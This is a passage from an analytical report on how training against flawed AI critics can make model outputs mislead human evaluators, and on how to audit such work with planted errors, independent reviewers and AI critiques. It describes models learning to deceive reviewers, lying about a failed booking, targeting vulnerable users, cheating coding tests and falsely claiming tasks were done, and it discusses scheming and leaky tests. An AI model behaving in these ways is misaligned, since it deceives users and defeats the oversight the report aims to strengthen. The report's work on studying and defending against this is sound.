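Lower effort does not seem to explain the evaluators' additional mistakes, since they used the full three minutes per question for both versions. On programs, they spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's work, compared with 540 for the other version, and wrote slightly more tests. Both averages are close to the 600-second limit, so most of the programmers were probably short of time.

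The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific critic, 76% with the general critic and 90% in programming, so a few gullible people cannot explain the result either. The programming result is the least certain of the three (p = 0.049) because it comes from ten people.

Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which the reward was true correctness, and had people judge 160 of the 250 items. Correctness went up, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false approvals increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. On the reading questions, this reward did not depend on the argument, and evaluators often found the argument unconvincing and said they were unsure. The control suggests that most of the increase in false approvals came from what the imperfect rewards favored rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

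The researchers also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to detect the wrong programs automatically. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage its work. The new probe did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model, so a company could not have used it in place of human reviewers.

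### The re-examination

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the study's code because they wanted to build on it. They published their findings, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on the blog of ICLR, the conference that had published the original paper. At first they reproduced the automatic measurements for the general critic, whose score rose during training while correctness fell slightly.

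But the trained models gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of their answers. The starting model that Wen and colleagues released already answered B 88.5% of the time. When Chandna and colleagues looked for the cause, they found that the code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average story's length.

GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the shortened stories in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set no longer contained enough information to determine the right answer. A model that got every answerable question right and guessed on the others would be correct only about 56% of the time, so training could do little to improve correctness, whatever the critic rewarded.

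The critics had even less information. They saw the question, the two answers and the generator's argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible without being able to check it.

The programming setting had milder problems. The setup cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. They made only a few small checks in this setting and trained no new programming model.

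For the general critic, they ran the training again with three changes. They gave the generator and the critic the whole story. They replaced Llama 2, which cannot take in more than 4,096 tokens, with Llama-3.1-8B. They also had the generator reason before answering and rewrote the critic's instructions. This time, correctness rose from 49% to 72%. They then restored the original restrictions on the story and kept the other two changes.

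| Run | Model and instructions | Story | Correctness | Score up while correctness fell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | Llama 2, original | Cut for generator, hidden from critic | About 52% → about 50% | Yes |
| All three changes | Llama 3.1, new | Complete for both | 49% → 72% | No |
| Restrictions restored | Llama 3.1, new | Cut for generator, hidden from critic | Little better than chance | No |

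The last two rows differ only in access to the full story, which therefore accounts for most of the gain in correctness. But score gaming was absent in the last run even though the generator and critic were as badly informed as in the original study, so the new model or the new instructions must have removed it. Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test those two changes separately, partly because each run with full stories occupied eight specialized processors for about three days. Yet in their summary they attribute the score gaming entirely to the missing information, which their ablation does not support.

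The last row is also less reassuring than it looks, because Chandna and colleagues counted a run as gaming only if correctness fell while the score rose. Correctness stayed near chance, so any rise in the score would have come without better work, which is the problem an audit is meant to detect.

However, they make a fair point about fragility. If a newer model or more realistic instructions can remove the effect, nobody should expect it in every RLHF project. They did not test the task-specific critic, but they see no reason it would avoid the same problems, since it had no access to the stories, even during training.

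The researchers did not repeat the human study with the repaired model, so the effect of the repairs on false approvals is unknown. The repaired model still got 28% of its answers wrong, and its arguments for those answers might be obviously flawed or as convincing as before.

### The authors' reply

Chandna and colleagues also posted their findings on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, under the same title. The full post includes a reply from the researchers who ran the original study.

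Wen and colleagues say they used flawed critics by design. They describe the project as a model organism, a system that researchers build to study a failure. They did not prompt the models to deceive, train them on examples of deception or explicitly reward deception. They argue that many ordinary reward functions can be exploited, so using one does not amount to deliberately eliciting bad behavior. They also consider misleading a person different enough from exploiting a critic to call it unintended.

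They reply that their setup is realistic because popular reinforcement learning software commonly truncates inputs and many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They withheld the passage from the task-specific critic to simulate people who have no time to check a long article. They stand by their claim but accept that intentionality is a spectrum and that people may disagree about what counts as intentional.

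The reply is more convincing about the critic than about the generator. A hurried person may well not check the source, so a critic that cannot check it is a reasonable stand-in, although the people whose judgments trained the task-specific critic had no time limit. But a company that wanted correct answers would give the generator the passage, so no similar argument explains why the generator could not read it.

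The original paper also called its method a standard RLHF pipeline and mentioned neither restriction, so readers could not account for them. *The Policy Cliff* calls the result for the general critic a "powerful, real-world demonstration" of its own theory.

The faults affect what we can conclude from the study about ordinary training, but human evaluators who had the passage in front of them still approved 65% to 70% of the trained models' wrong answers. The study therefore shows that training against a critic that cannot see the evidence can produce work that misleads evaluators who are short of time. Many critics of research reports similarly see only the text, not the data, code or cited sources.

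### Quick and careful review

The study is much more relevant to quick reviews than to careful ones. Its readers had three minutes, whereas the experts who judged research plans in the project at Meta had 45. The study used skilled readers without special knowledge of the subject, and its programmers were students. Wen and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not test more and less capable evaluators.

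The gold labels are evidence that careful people can do better than the time-limited evaluators. Groups of readers supplied the correct answers to the questions and programmers wrote the tests, all without a time limit. But those readers worked from the passage and the question, with no model arguing for the wrong answer, so the study can't show whether ample time would protect a reviewer who starts from a persuasive argument.

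For a company choosing between many half-hour reviews and a few four-hour ones, the study supports the assumption that optimization can sharply lower the detection rate of quick reviews, but it provides no figure for thorough ones.

### Solutions that become harder to check

Experiments at OpenAI offer independent evidence that training can make a model's work harder for people to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems with known answers. In the main study, 75 people gave 15,983 verdicts on whether solutions were valid. They had 45 seconds for each solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper.

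When the only reward was a correct final answer, the model solved more problems, but it wrote longer solutions and worked through each problem in several ways. Late in training, its solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. The judges became slower and less accurate, most of all on problems the model could not solve reliably.

This training involved no critic, so outputs can become harder to check even without a reward for persuasion. A reward for the final answer does not train a generator to explain its answer clearly. Wen and colleagues saw something similar in their control, where the arguments often left evaluators unsure.

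Kirchner and colleagues then added a small critic, the verifier, and gave the generator two roles. The generator earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong ones in the sneaky role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions. Over the rounds, people became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones.

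Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes. A later one calculated how much paint was needed to cover 1,150 square feet at 400 square feet per gallon. It gave 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, and so rounded up to four gallons instead of three. The remaining steps followed correctly from that one error.

Wrong solutions that fooled a small AI critic were also harder for people to catch. This is the study's most relevant finding for the worry about audits, but also its weakest. It comes from a pilot in which ten people had one minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may simply have been tired by the later rounds. The study also rewarded the sneaky generator for being wrong, which ordinary training does not do deliberately.

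The same pilot included a generator rewarded only with the verifier's score, as in ordinary training against a critic. The researchers ended each round once fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct. People's accuracy did not differ significantly across three rounds. The comparison has no figure from before training, so it can't show whether exploiting the critic made wrong solutions harder to catch than before training.

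The results for the helpful generator suggest a partial remedy. By the end of training, it solved more problems than the original model, and people could judge its solutions just as easily. But it solved fewer problems than the generator trained on correctness alone, a shortfall the researchers call a legibility tax.

### Training on user feedback

A user's thumbs-up takes even less time than a three-minute review, and OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is an example of training on such feedback in a released product. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from users played by other language models.

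In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to give a poor rating if the assistant admitted it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder to spot. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

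The trained model could also target particular users. In therapy-style conversations, the researchers made only 2% of users respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users such encouragement and to behave properly with nearly everyone else. A random sample of 200 such conversations would include about four with vulnerable users, so auditors could easily miss the behavior or dismiss it as a rare mistake.

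Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its work. Expert auditors have the same protection as long as the generator cannot learn who they are or what they tend to approve. The study shows what a model can learn from exploitable ratings, but it included no real users, so the researchers had to assume how exploitable people are.

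*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the training also increased four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). These results fit the pattern of ratings rising while honesty declines, but they do not measure false approvals, because the ratings were for satisfaction rather than correctness.

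### Persuasion by recent models

The generators in these training experiments are small or old. Evidence about recent models comes from research on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed a British policy question by text with an AI or a human persuader and rated their agreement before and after. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

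The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a nonpolitical conversation, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

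In this research, experts persuaded ordinary survey participants, who were asked for an opinion and were not told to look for errors. The results therefore provide little direct evidence about specialists who review a report.

Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Listeners mostly could not tell when claims were false. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate correlated only 0.05 with the feeling that the partner had lied or made things up. If reviewers respond similarly to the number of claims, a generator that learns to write longer reports could win more approval without being right more often.

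Hackenburg and colleagues also limited the AI to messages about as short and as slow as a debater's. The AI then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Because the limit changed both length and speed, the experiment doesn't show whether extra time alone would have helped the listeners. An auditor with a whole day still faces every claim in a long report but can check them one at a time.

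Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline does not help an audit, because experts record their verdicts soon after reading.

### The missing test

None of these experiments both trained a generator against an AI critic and measured how many of its wrong outputs specialists approved when they had ample time. The project at Meta came closest, but research plans have no known answers, so Goel and colleagues could not count false approvals.

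The missing test would use difficult tasks whose answers other specialists had established without seeing the generator's work. Blinded reviewers would judge outputs from before and after training with no time limit, and a second group could judge the same outputs under a time limit. If false approvals rose after training only in the hurried group, a company could protect its audits by paying for longer reviews, but if they rose in both groups, longer reviews would not be enough.

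A large developer could afford the test. Training might lower the unhurried specialists' detection rate as much as it did for Wen and colleagues' readers, from 59% to 35%. In that case, by the usual sample-size formula, about 66 wrong outputs from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the fall. With an equal number of sound outputs mixed in, the unhurried reviews would cost about $160,000, assuming four hours per review and the $150 an hour used earlier. Detecting a fall of only ten points would take nearly six times as many reviews.

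## Measuring and raising the auditors' detection rate

A company can find out how many flaws its experts miss by putting known flaws into some reports and counting how many the experts find. Medical journals have tested their reviewers this way since the 1990s.

### What unaided reviewers miss

At the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that was about to be published and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who responded commented on an average of two weaknesses, according to the results published in 1998. Smith (1997), the journal's editor, wrote in the editorial *Peer review* that nobody found more than five and 16% found none.

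If every reviewer had the same one-in-four chance of noticing each weakness, only about 10% would have found none. The actual share was higher, which suggests that some reviewers were much less thorough than others, so an audit's detection rate depends partly on who reads which report.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, ran a larger test at the same journal. They sent 607 reviewers the same three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%.

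These counts may understate what the reviewers noticed. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor at Oxford who reviewed the paper with eight weaknesses, wrote to *Times Higher Education* that she had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted, but they never asked. She suspects that many reviewers did the same. A reviewer who stops after three fatal flaws has recognized that the paper is unpublishable, but the experiment counts the other five weaknesses as missed.

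But early stopping can't explain all the misses. In the 2008 study, reviewers who did not recommend rejection had found no fatal flaw to stop at, yet they found fewer errors than reviewers who did recommend it. Fewer than 40% of those who did not recommend rejection reported the most frequently noticed error, a biased procedure for assigning patients to treatments.

The experiments measured the share of errors that reviewers noticed, but an audit's detection rate is the share of flawed reports in which auditors notice at least one flaw. If a reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing each of nine errors in a paper, independently, the chance of noticing at least one is 95%. If the paper has only one error, the chance is 29%. Optimization tends to remove the flaws that are easiest to see, so a critic-optimized report with a single remaining flaw is closer to the one-error case.

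Reviewers also miss flaws that would take a minute to check. GPTZero, which sells AI detection tools, examined 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found at least 100 fabricated citations across 51 of them, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper. One citation listed John Doe and Jane Smith as authors, and one paper contained 15 fabricated citations.

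The 51 papers are about 1% of those examined, but this does not give a detection rate, because nobody counted the fabricated citations that reviewers caught. The fabricated citations also don't show that the papers' findings are wrong. Reviewers probably missed them because they rarely look up references. If so, greater expertise would not help unless someone told reviewers to look them up.

### Planting errors in an audit

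Suppose the company is about to audit 200 approved reports. It asks specialists who will not take part in the audit to prepare 50 more, each with one planted error. They start from reports that have passed a long review, because existing flaws would distort the count of errors found. For each planted error, they write down what they changed, why it undermines the conclusion, and what an expert would have to notice for the error to count as found.

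Planting one error per report works best. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes manuscripts with ten deliberate errors each. Including that many is useful for teaching a range of topics, but in an audit, an expert could correctly reject the report after noticing only the easiest one.

Experts should not be able to spot an edit without seeing the problem it introduces. If a specialist changes a sample size in the methods section but forgets the abstract, experts may notice the mismatch and miss the deeper problem. To check for this, the company can ask someone to guess which reports have been edited. McAleese and colleagues ran a similar test with code by training models to recognize programs into which contractors had inserted bugs. Small models struggled to do so.

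The company should also make harmless edits of similar length to 50 sound reports. With these controls, auditors can't identify the flawed reports just by spotting signs of editing, and the company can estimate the false-alarm rate.

The experts then receive all 300 reports in random order and the same format. They should know that some reports contain planted errors, but not how many or which ones. If the share is high, they may read more suspiciously than they would in ordinary work. In the 1998 experiment, reviewers who did not know they were in a study performed about the same as those who did, but it did not test telling reviewers to expect planted errors. The company leaves the 100 edited reports out of its estimate of the flaw rate and makes sure nobody releases them.

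Someone other than the person who planted an error should decide whether an expert found it. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors typically rated their own descriptions of the bugs they had inserted higher than independent raters did. Raters also agreed more when they had a written description of the bug.

The company should record both whether the expert marked the report as flawed and whether the expert identified the planted error. Suppose experts identify the planted error in 35% of the reports that contain one, and mark 5% of the rest as flawed for a mistaken reason. They then mark about 38% of the flawed reports. The company should use the 38% in the formula that corrects an observed flaw rate for reviewer error, and the 35% to measure how often experts can see the problem.

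The table shows how precise the detection rate is when experts mark 40% of the reports with planted errors. The last column gives the corrected flaw rate for an audit in which experts marked 10% of ordinary reports and raised false alarms on 5% of sound ones. This correction ignores chance variation in the 10% and 5% figures.

| Planted errors | Reports marked | 95% interval for detection rate | Corrected flaw rate |
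|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 28% to 54% | 10% to 22% |
| 100 | 40 | 31% to 50% | 11% to 19% |
| 200 | 80 | 33% to 47% | 12% to 18% |

At four hours per report and $150 an hour, reviewing 50 planted errors costs $30,000 and reviewing 200 costs $120,000.

The intervals assume that each report contains a different error. Having many experts read the same few reports gives a precise detection rate for those reports only. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper in the 2008 study, but there were only three papers and 27 major errors. A company that can get 200 reviews learns more from 200 reports with different errors, each read once, than from 10 such reports read 20 times each.

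### Making planted errors hard enough

Planted errors may be easier to find than the flaws that remain after optimization. The measured detection rate would then be too high, which would make the corrected flaw rate too low.

Planted errors can be harder to find than natural ones. McAleese and colleagues compared bugs that contractors had inserted into ChatGPT's code with bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and a human rater had already noticed. The inserted bugs were harder for people to find and more severe on average. But the natural bugs were in the sample only because someone had found them, so the comparison is weak evidence about natural bugs that everyone missed.

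The best safeguard is to plant only errors that the critic misses. McAleese and colleagues gave their contractors access to an AI critic and asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this, but the bugs became noticeably subtler to both them and AI critics.

An audit needs a stricter rule, because a critic that catches a bug 80% of the time still has a 49% chance of missing it at least once in three attempts. The company should put each altered report through its normal approval process and keep only those that the critic approves. If the critic approves 5% of flawed reports, the specialists would need about 1,000 attempts to get 50 approved. They can reduce that number by revising each report in response to the critic's objections while leaving the error in place, which also imitates how a generator gets flawed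 work approved.

The errors people invent may still differ from those a generator makes. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert subtle problems that resemble a model's natural mistakes. A company could have its generator write a report that reaches a conclusion known to be wrong, then have specialists confirm where the argument fails.

Another source is approved reports in which a much longer review, a failed replication or a user's complaint later revealed a flaw. The company can give these to experts who haven't seen them before. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* assembled a public collection of this kind, with 91 errors from 83 published papers. Each error was serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction, and the researchers checked them with the papers' authors.

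Such flaws occurred naturally and survived at least one review. But somebody eventually found them, so experts may do worse on flaws that nobody has found yet. A company that uses both sources should report a detection rate for each and treat even the lower one as optimistic.

### Training, time and access to sources

Planted errors can also show whether an aid helps experts find more flaws. Journals have mostly tried training. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, randomly assigned *BMJ* reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught package or no training. Both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the untrained group, but the advantage was no longer apparent six months later, according to a summary by ASAPbio. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. In an audit, that could mean more false alarms as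 well as more flaws found, so the company should measure both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate for any aid.

Evidence on whether extra time helps auditors find more errors is mostly indirect. Reviewers in the *BMJ* training trial missed most of the errors, although *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that they spent just under two hours per paper on average. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues took a median of 50 minutes. The researchers attribute the contractors' misses first to short reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular programming libraries, and last to the difficulty of the bugs. More time would mainly help with the first.

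A company could measure the effect of review time directly by randomly assigning planted errors to one-hour and four-hour reviews. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60%, it would need about 97 errors in each group. The reviews would take 485 hours and cost about $73,000. That is expensive for one experiment, but less than the $90,000 that moving from one-hour to four-hour reviews would add to every audit of 200 reports.

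Access to sources matters most for flaws that are invisible in the text. An audit of 2.47 million biomedical papers, published in *The Lancet*, found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, the auditors counted a reference as fabricated if its title was missing from four major databases. The fabricated references fit their papers' topics and often named real researchers, so careful reading would not have been enough to detect them.

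The study's lead author, Maxim Topaz, started the project after an AI tool inserted a fabricated citation into one of his papers. He told CBS News, in *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, that the citation passed several layers of review before an editor noticed it. Software can search for cited titles before an expert opens the report. The expert can then spend the time checking whether a real source supports the claim, which a title search can't establish.

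With a paper's code and data, auditors can check it more deeply by rerunning its experiments. Researchers at SAI Labs used AI agents to do this for papers accepted for oral presentation at ICML 2026, another leading AI conference. For 58 of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced no more than two claims, according to figures in Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*. Some of these failures may be due to the agents' own mistakes or missing materials, so experts should treat them as places to look rather than as confirmed errors.

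The company can also require experts to reconstruct key steps. The expert works out the calculation or proof of a central claim from the data or assumptions before reading the report's version, then compares the two. This protects against fluent arguments that skip over their weakest point, because the expert can't accept a step without doing it. Reconstruction is slow, so the company should choose in advance the steps that would overturn the conclusion if they were wrong.

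### Independent pairs

Two experts together catch more flaws than one, unless both miss the same ones. If they judge the same reports separately, their results can also be used to check the detection rate without planting errors. Suppose one expert finds 20 flawed reports and another finds 18, all confirmed, and 12 reports are on both lists. The second expert found 12 of the first one's 20, which suggests that the second expert's detection rate is 60%. There are then about 18/0.6 = 30 flawed reports in total, of which the pair found 26.

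This method, known as capture–recapture, comes from estimates of animal populations. It assumes that one expert is no more likely to find a flaw when the other has found it. Obvious flaws violate that assumption, because both experts tend to find them. The calculation then overstates the detection rate and understates the number of flaws that nobody found. If it gives a much lower detection rate than the planted errors did, the planted errors were probably too easy to find.

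### AI-written critiques

An AI model can read a report first and point out possible flaws for the expert to check. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early test of this with CriticGPT, a code reviewer they built from GPT-4 in 2024. They trained it on contractors' ratings of critiques, mostly critiques of code with inserted bugs.

CriticGPT found substantially more of the inserted bugs than human contractors with a median of five years' Python experience. Ordinary ChatGPT also found more than the contractors. But both models reported nonexistent or trivial problems far more often than people did. Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one.

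Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than those who worked alone. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented problems. The contractors therefore helped mostly by removing false criticisms. The researchers had pre-filled each contractor's response with CriticGPT's comments, and contractors often kept or deleted these but less often added their own. People who start from a finished list may stop looking for what it is missing.

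In another of their tests, people rechecked ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. Second raters who saw a CriticGPT critique reporting a problem substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. Some of the difference must come from selection, since the 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized. The second raters may also have accepted some criticisms too readily.

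More recent tests of assisted reviewing have measured outcomes other than detection rate. In one, a system called Review Feedback Agent used five language models to comment on reviewers' drafts. PCtipp's *KI beurteilt wissenschaftliche Arbeiten besser* reports that 27% of reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, and that experts who did not know which reviews had been assisted found the assisted ones clearer and more informative. The assisted reviews could still have overlooked the same flaws as the unassisted ones.

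Qazinform reports that 35% of 733 surveyed researchers who submitted papers to ICML 2026 said a Google tool had identified errors in their manuscripts. But the respondents were checking their own work, and the survey can't measure how many errors the tool missed.

### Aids that share the critic's blind spots

An AI aid is least useful when it resembles the critic used in training, because the flaws left in approved reports are the ones that critic missed. The same model, or a related one with similar training, is likely to miss many of them too. It may also make the experts less careful, because when they see a critique that lists only minor issues, they may assume somebody has already checked the rest.

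An aid can perform well on ordinary planted errors and still miss the flaws that the critic missed. Suppose experts alone detect 40% of flawed reports, and the aid detects 90% of planted errors. If their misses are independent, together they catch 94% of the planted errors. But if the aid misses every real flaw that the critic missed, the experts still catch only 40% of those flaws, or fewer if they rely on the aid.

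The company would then use 94% as the detection rate when correcting its results. If experts marked 10% of reports as flawed, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the company would estimate a flaw rate of 5.6% when the true rate was 14.3%. If it planted only errors that the critic had approved, it would discover the problem before the audit, because the aid would find few of them.

The aid should therefore come from a different developer than the critic, where possible, and the company should test it on errors that the critic missed. The two may still make some of the same mistakes. A tool that works differently, such as a proof checker or a program that reruns the analysis, is less likely to share the critic's weaknesses.

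### Recording a verdict before seeing the critic's

People tend to anchor on advice, which means that their own judgment moves toward it even when it is wrong. In a 2026 experiment, researchers gave 225 physicians written cases in neurological intensive care along with AI advice. When the researchers had steered the advice toward a harmful choice, the physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% when they had not. Only two physicians detected the manipulation, as Hudes reports in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*

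The advice was deliberately wrong, so 49.4% does not estimate how often ordinary AI advice causes harm. But the situation is similar to auditing flawed reports that the critic approved, since the critic's verdict on those reports is always wrong. Showing experts that verdict first steers them toward approving the flawed reports the audit is meant to find.

Each expert should therefore read the report alone and record a verdict, the reasons for it and a confidence level. The company locks this record before showing the expert any AI critique. The expert can then change the verdict but must give a reason. The critique should list specific problems that the expert can check, without an overall score or a recommendation to approve.

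Keeping both verdicts shows what the critique contributed. In this example, experts judge 50 reports with planted errors and 50 sound controls.

| | Flawed reports marked | Sound reports marked |
|---|---|---|
| Before the critique | 20 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Newly marked afterward | 12 | 5 |
| Withdrawn afterward | 3 | 1 |
| Final verdict | 29 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

The critique raises the detection rate from 40% to 58%, but it also raises the false-alarm rate from 4% to 12%. The three withdrawn marks are the most worrying, because experts had found a real flaw and the critique led them to change their minds. A company that recorded only the final verdicts would not know about these reversals.

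The first verdict also keeps one part of the audit independent of AI. If a later version of the aid misses the same errors as the critic, the company can go back to the unaided verdicts. Reading the report without the aid first takes longer, and experts may become attached to their initial view. Randomly giving some reports to experts who never see a critique would show whether the extra step is worth the added time and that risk.

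### Whether people are the better judges

Expert audits rely on people finding flaws that AI critics miss. A 2026 study by Gary King and Steven Worthington at Harvard appears to challenge this assumption. They took 134 human reviews of 124 papers from a service that pays reviewers well, and had Claude Opus review the same papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rated the AI review higher in every pair. Three former journal editors judged ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review in 87% of comparisons, according to Times Higher Education.

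If each editor judged all ten pairs, 87% is 26 of 30 comparisons. If those comparisons were independent, the 95% interval would be 70% to 95%. But three editors judging the same pair are likely to agree for the same reasons. With only ten independent pairs, the interval would be about 56% to 97%. The editors' preference for AI reviews is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

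A larger problem is that the editors did not have the papers, as the political scientist Musgrave points out, so they could assess how a review was written but not whether its criticisms were right. A review that invents a serious problem might look better to them than one that correctly finds nothing wrong. Musgrave also objects that the study did not test whether the editors simply preferred the AI's style, and that its scoring criteria rewarded thorough coverage, whereas a good human reviewer may concentrate on the most important point.

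Musgrave reached these criticisms partly with the help of a review by Claude Opus 5.5, which described the paper's conclusions as overstated. He found the review useful, but he doesn't accept AI review as a substitute for human judgment.

Other evidence that favors AI reviewers is harder to dismiss. In *Prompt from new AI reviewer paper*, Costello (2026) reports that 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, or nearly six hours per paper. They found current AI reviewers competitive with even the top-rated human reviewers.

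In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California reported giving 15 language models the planted-error test from 2008. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors and the weakest model found more than half, while the human reviewers had found 27%, according to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* To rule out memorized answers, the team planted the same 14 types of error in 58 clinical trials published in 2026, and the best model found 99% of the errors.

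Two AI models scored the reviews against a fixed answer key, with authorship hidden (Гоменюк, 2026, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*). Unlike King and Worthington's editors, the models checked whether a review had found a particular error.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because nobody had told the 2008 reviewers to list every error. The models also reported problems in 14% to 29% of cases without planted errors, though some of those problems may have been real. In an audit of 200 reports, 30 of them flawed, a model that detected 96% of the flawed reports and wrongly flagged 14% to 29% of the sound ones would catch about 29 flawed reports and flag between 24 and 49 sound ones, and experts would still have to tell them apart.

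Clinical trials follow strict rules, so models can spot departures from them more easily. The best models of 2025 scored only about 21% on the 91 natural errors in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*. Newer models would probably do better, and the two tests cover different fields, so we can't attribute the whole gap to planted errors. But we can no longer safely assume that people are better than models at finding standard methodological errors.

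An audit can still benefit from people who are worse reviewers than the critic overall, as long as they catch flaws it misses. Suppose a critic rejects 960 of 1,000 flawed reports and approves the other 40. A second model that misses the same flaws would find none of those 40. Experts who detect 27% of flaws, and are just as likely to detect the ones the critic misses, would find about 11. If those flaws are harder for people too, and experts detect only 5% of them, they would find two.

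The company can estimate which of these cases applies by testing its experts and several AI models on the same set of flaws that the critic approved. If a model from another developer finds more of the flaws than the experts do, with few false alarms, the company should have that model read every audited report after the experts record their first verdicts.

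## Auditing alignment research and long arguments

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Bowkis and colleagues describe a leading plan for automating it, in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to make the next generation safe. That research contributes to an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. If the probability is low enough, the developer releases the model.

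They argue that such research could pass extensive human checks and still be badly wrong, even if the agents doing it don't intend to deceive. In science, later experiments usually expose mistaken judgments, but here the mistake might be discovered only after a dangerous model is released. The paper reports no experiment of its own. It gives five reasons to expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to find than errors in human research, and a better audit would help with some of these problems much more than with others.

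### Errors that escape review

Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the rest. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. People can now catch most of these failures fairly easily, but that may change as agents take on work that is harder to check.

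A held-out audit with planted errors helps with this, unless the auditors have the same blind spots as the people who supplied the training labels. In that case, the generator has already learned to exploit those blind spots. Also, nobody can plant an error that the whole field mistakes for sound reasoning.

AI agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would. In one of the paper's examples, an agent writes a test for scheming and names the file scheming_test.py, which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Auditing can help a lot with this kind of mistake, because once someone has noticed it, auditors can add it to their checklist and software can search for it. Subtler leaks are harder to find. Models can infer who wrote a text from small clues, so the wording of a test could reveal that it is a test without any reviewer noticing.

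Agents can write far more papers than people can read. Sampling solves part of this problem, since 200 reviews estimate the flaw rate about as precisely for a million papers as for 10,000. But a flaw rate of 1% means 100 flawed papers in the smaller collection and 10,000 in the larger one, and the safety assessment may depend on one of them. Experts should read every paper that the assessment depends on. If an agent picks those papers, though, the assessment also depends on the agent's judgment of what matters.

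Finally, a method for controlling superintelligent AI might rely on concepts that no human expert understands. More time and better access to data would not help an auditor who cannot tell a valid step from an invalid one. This concern matters least for research at or below human level. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike argues that people will be able to read and understand the work of a human-level automated researcher, and that such a researcher could then work on the harder problem of aligning superintelligence.

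### Ten papers with one doubtful assumption

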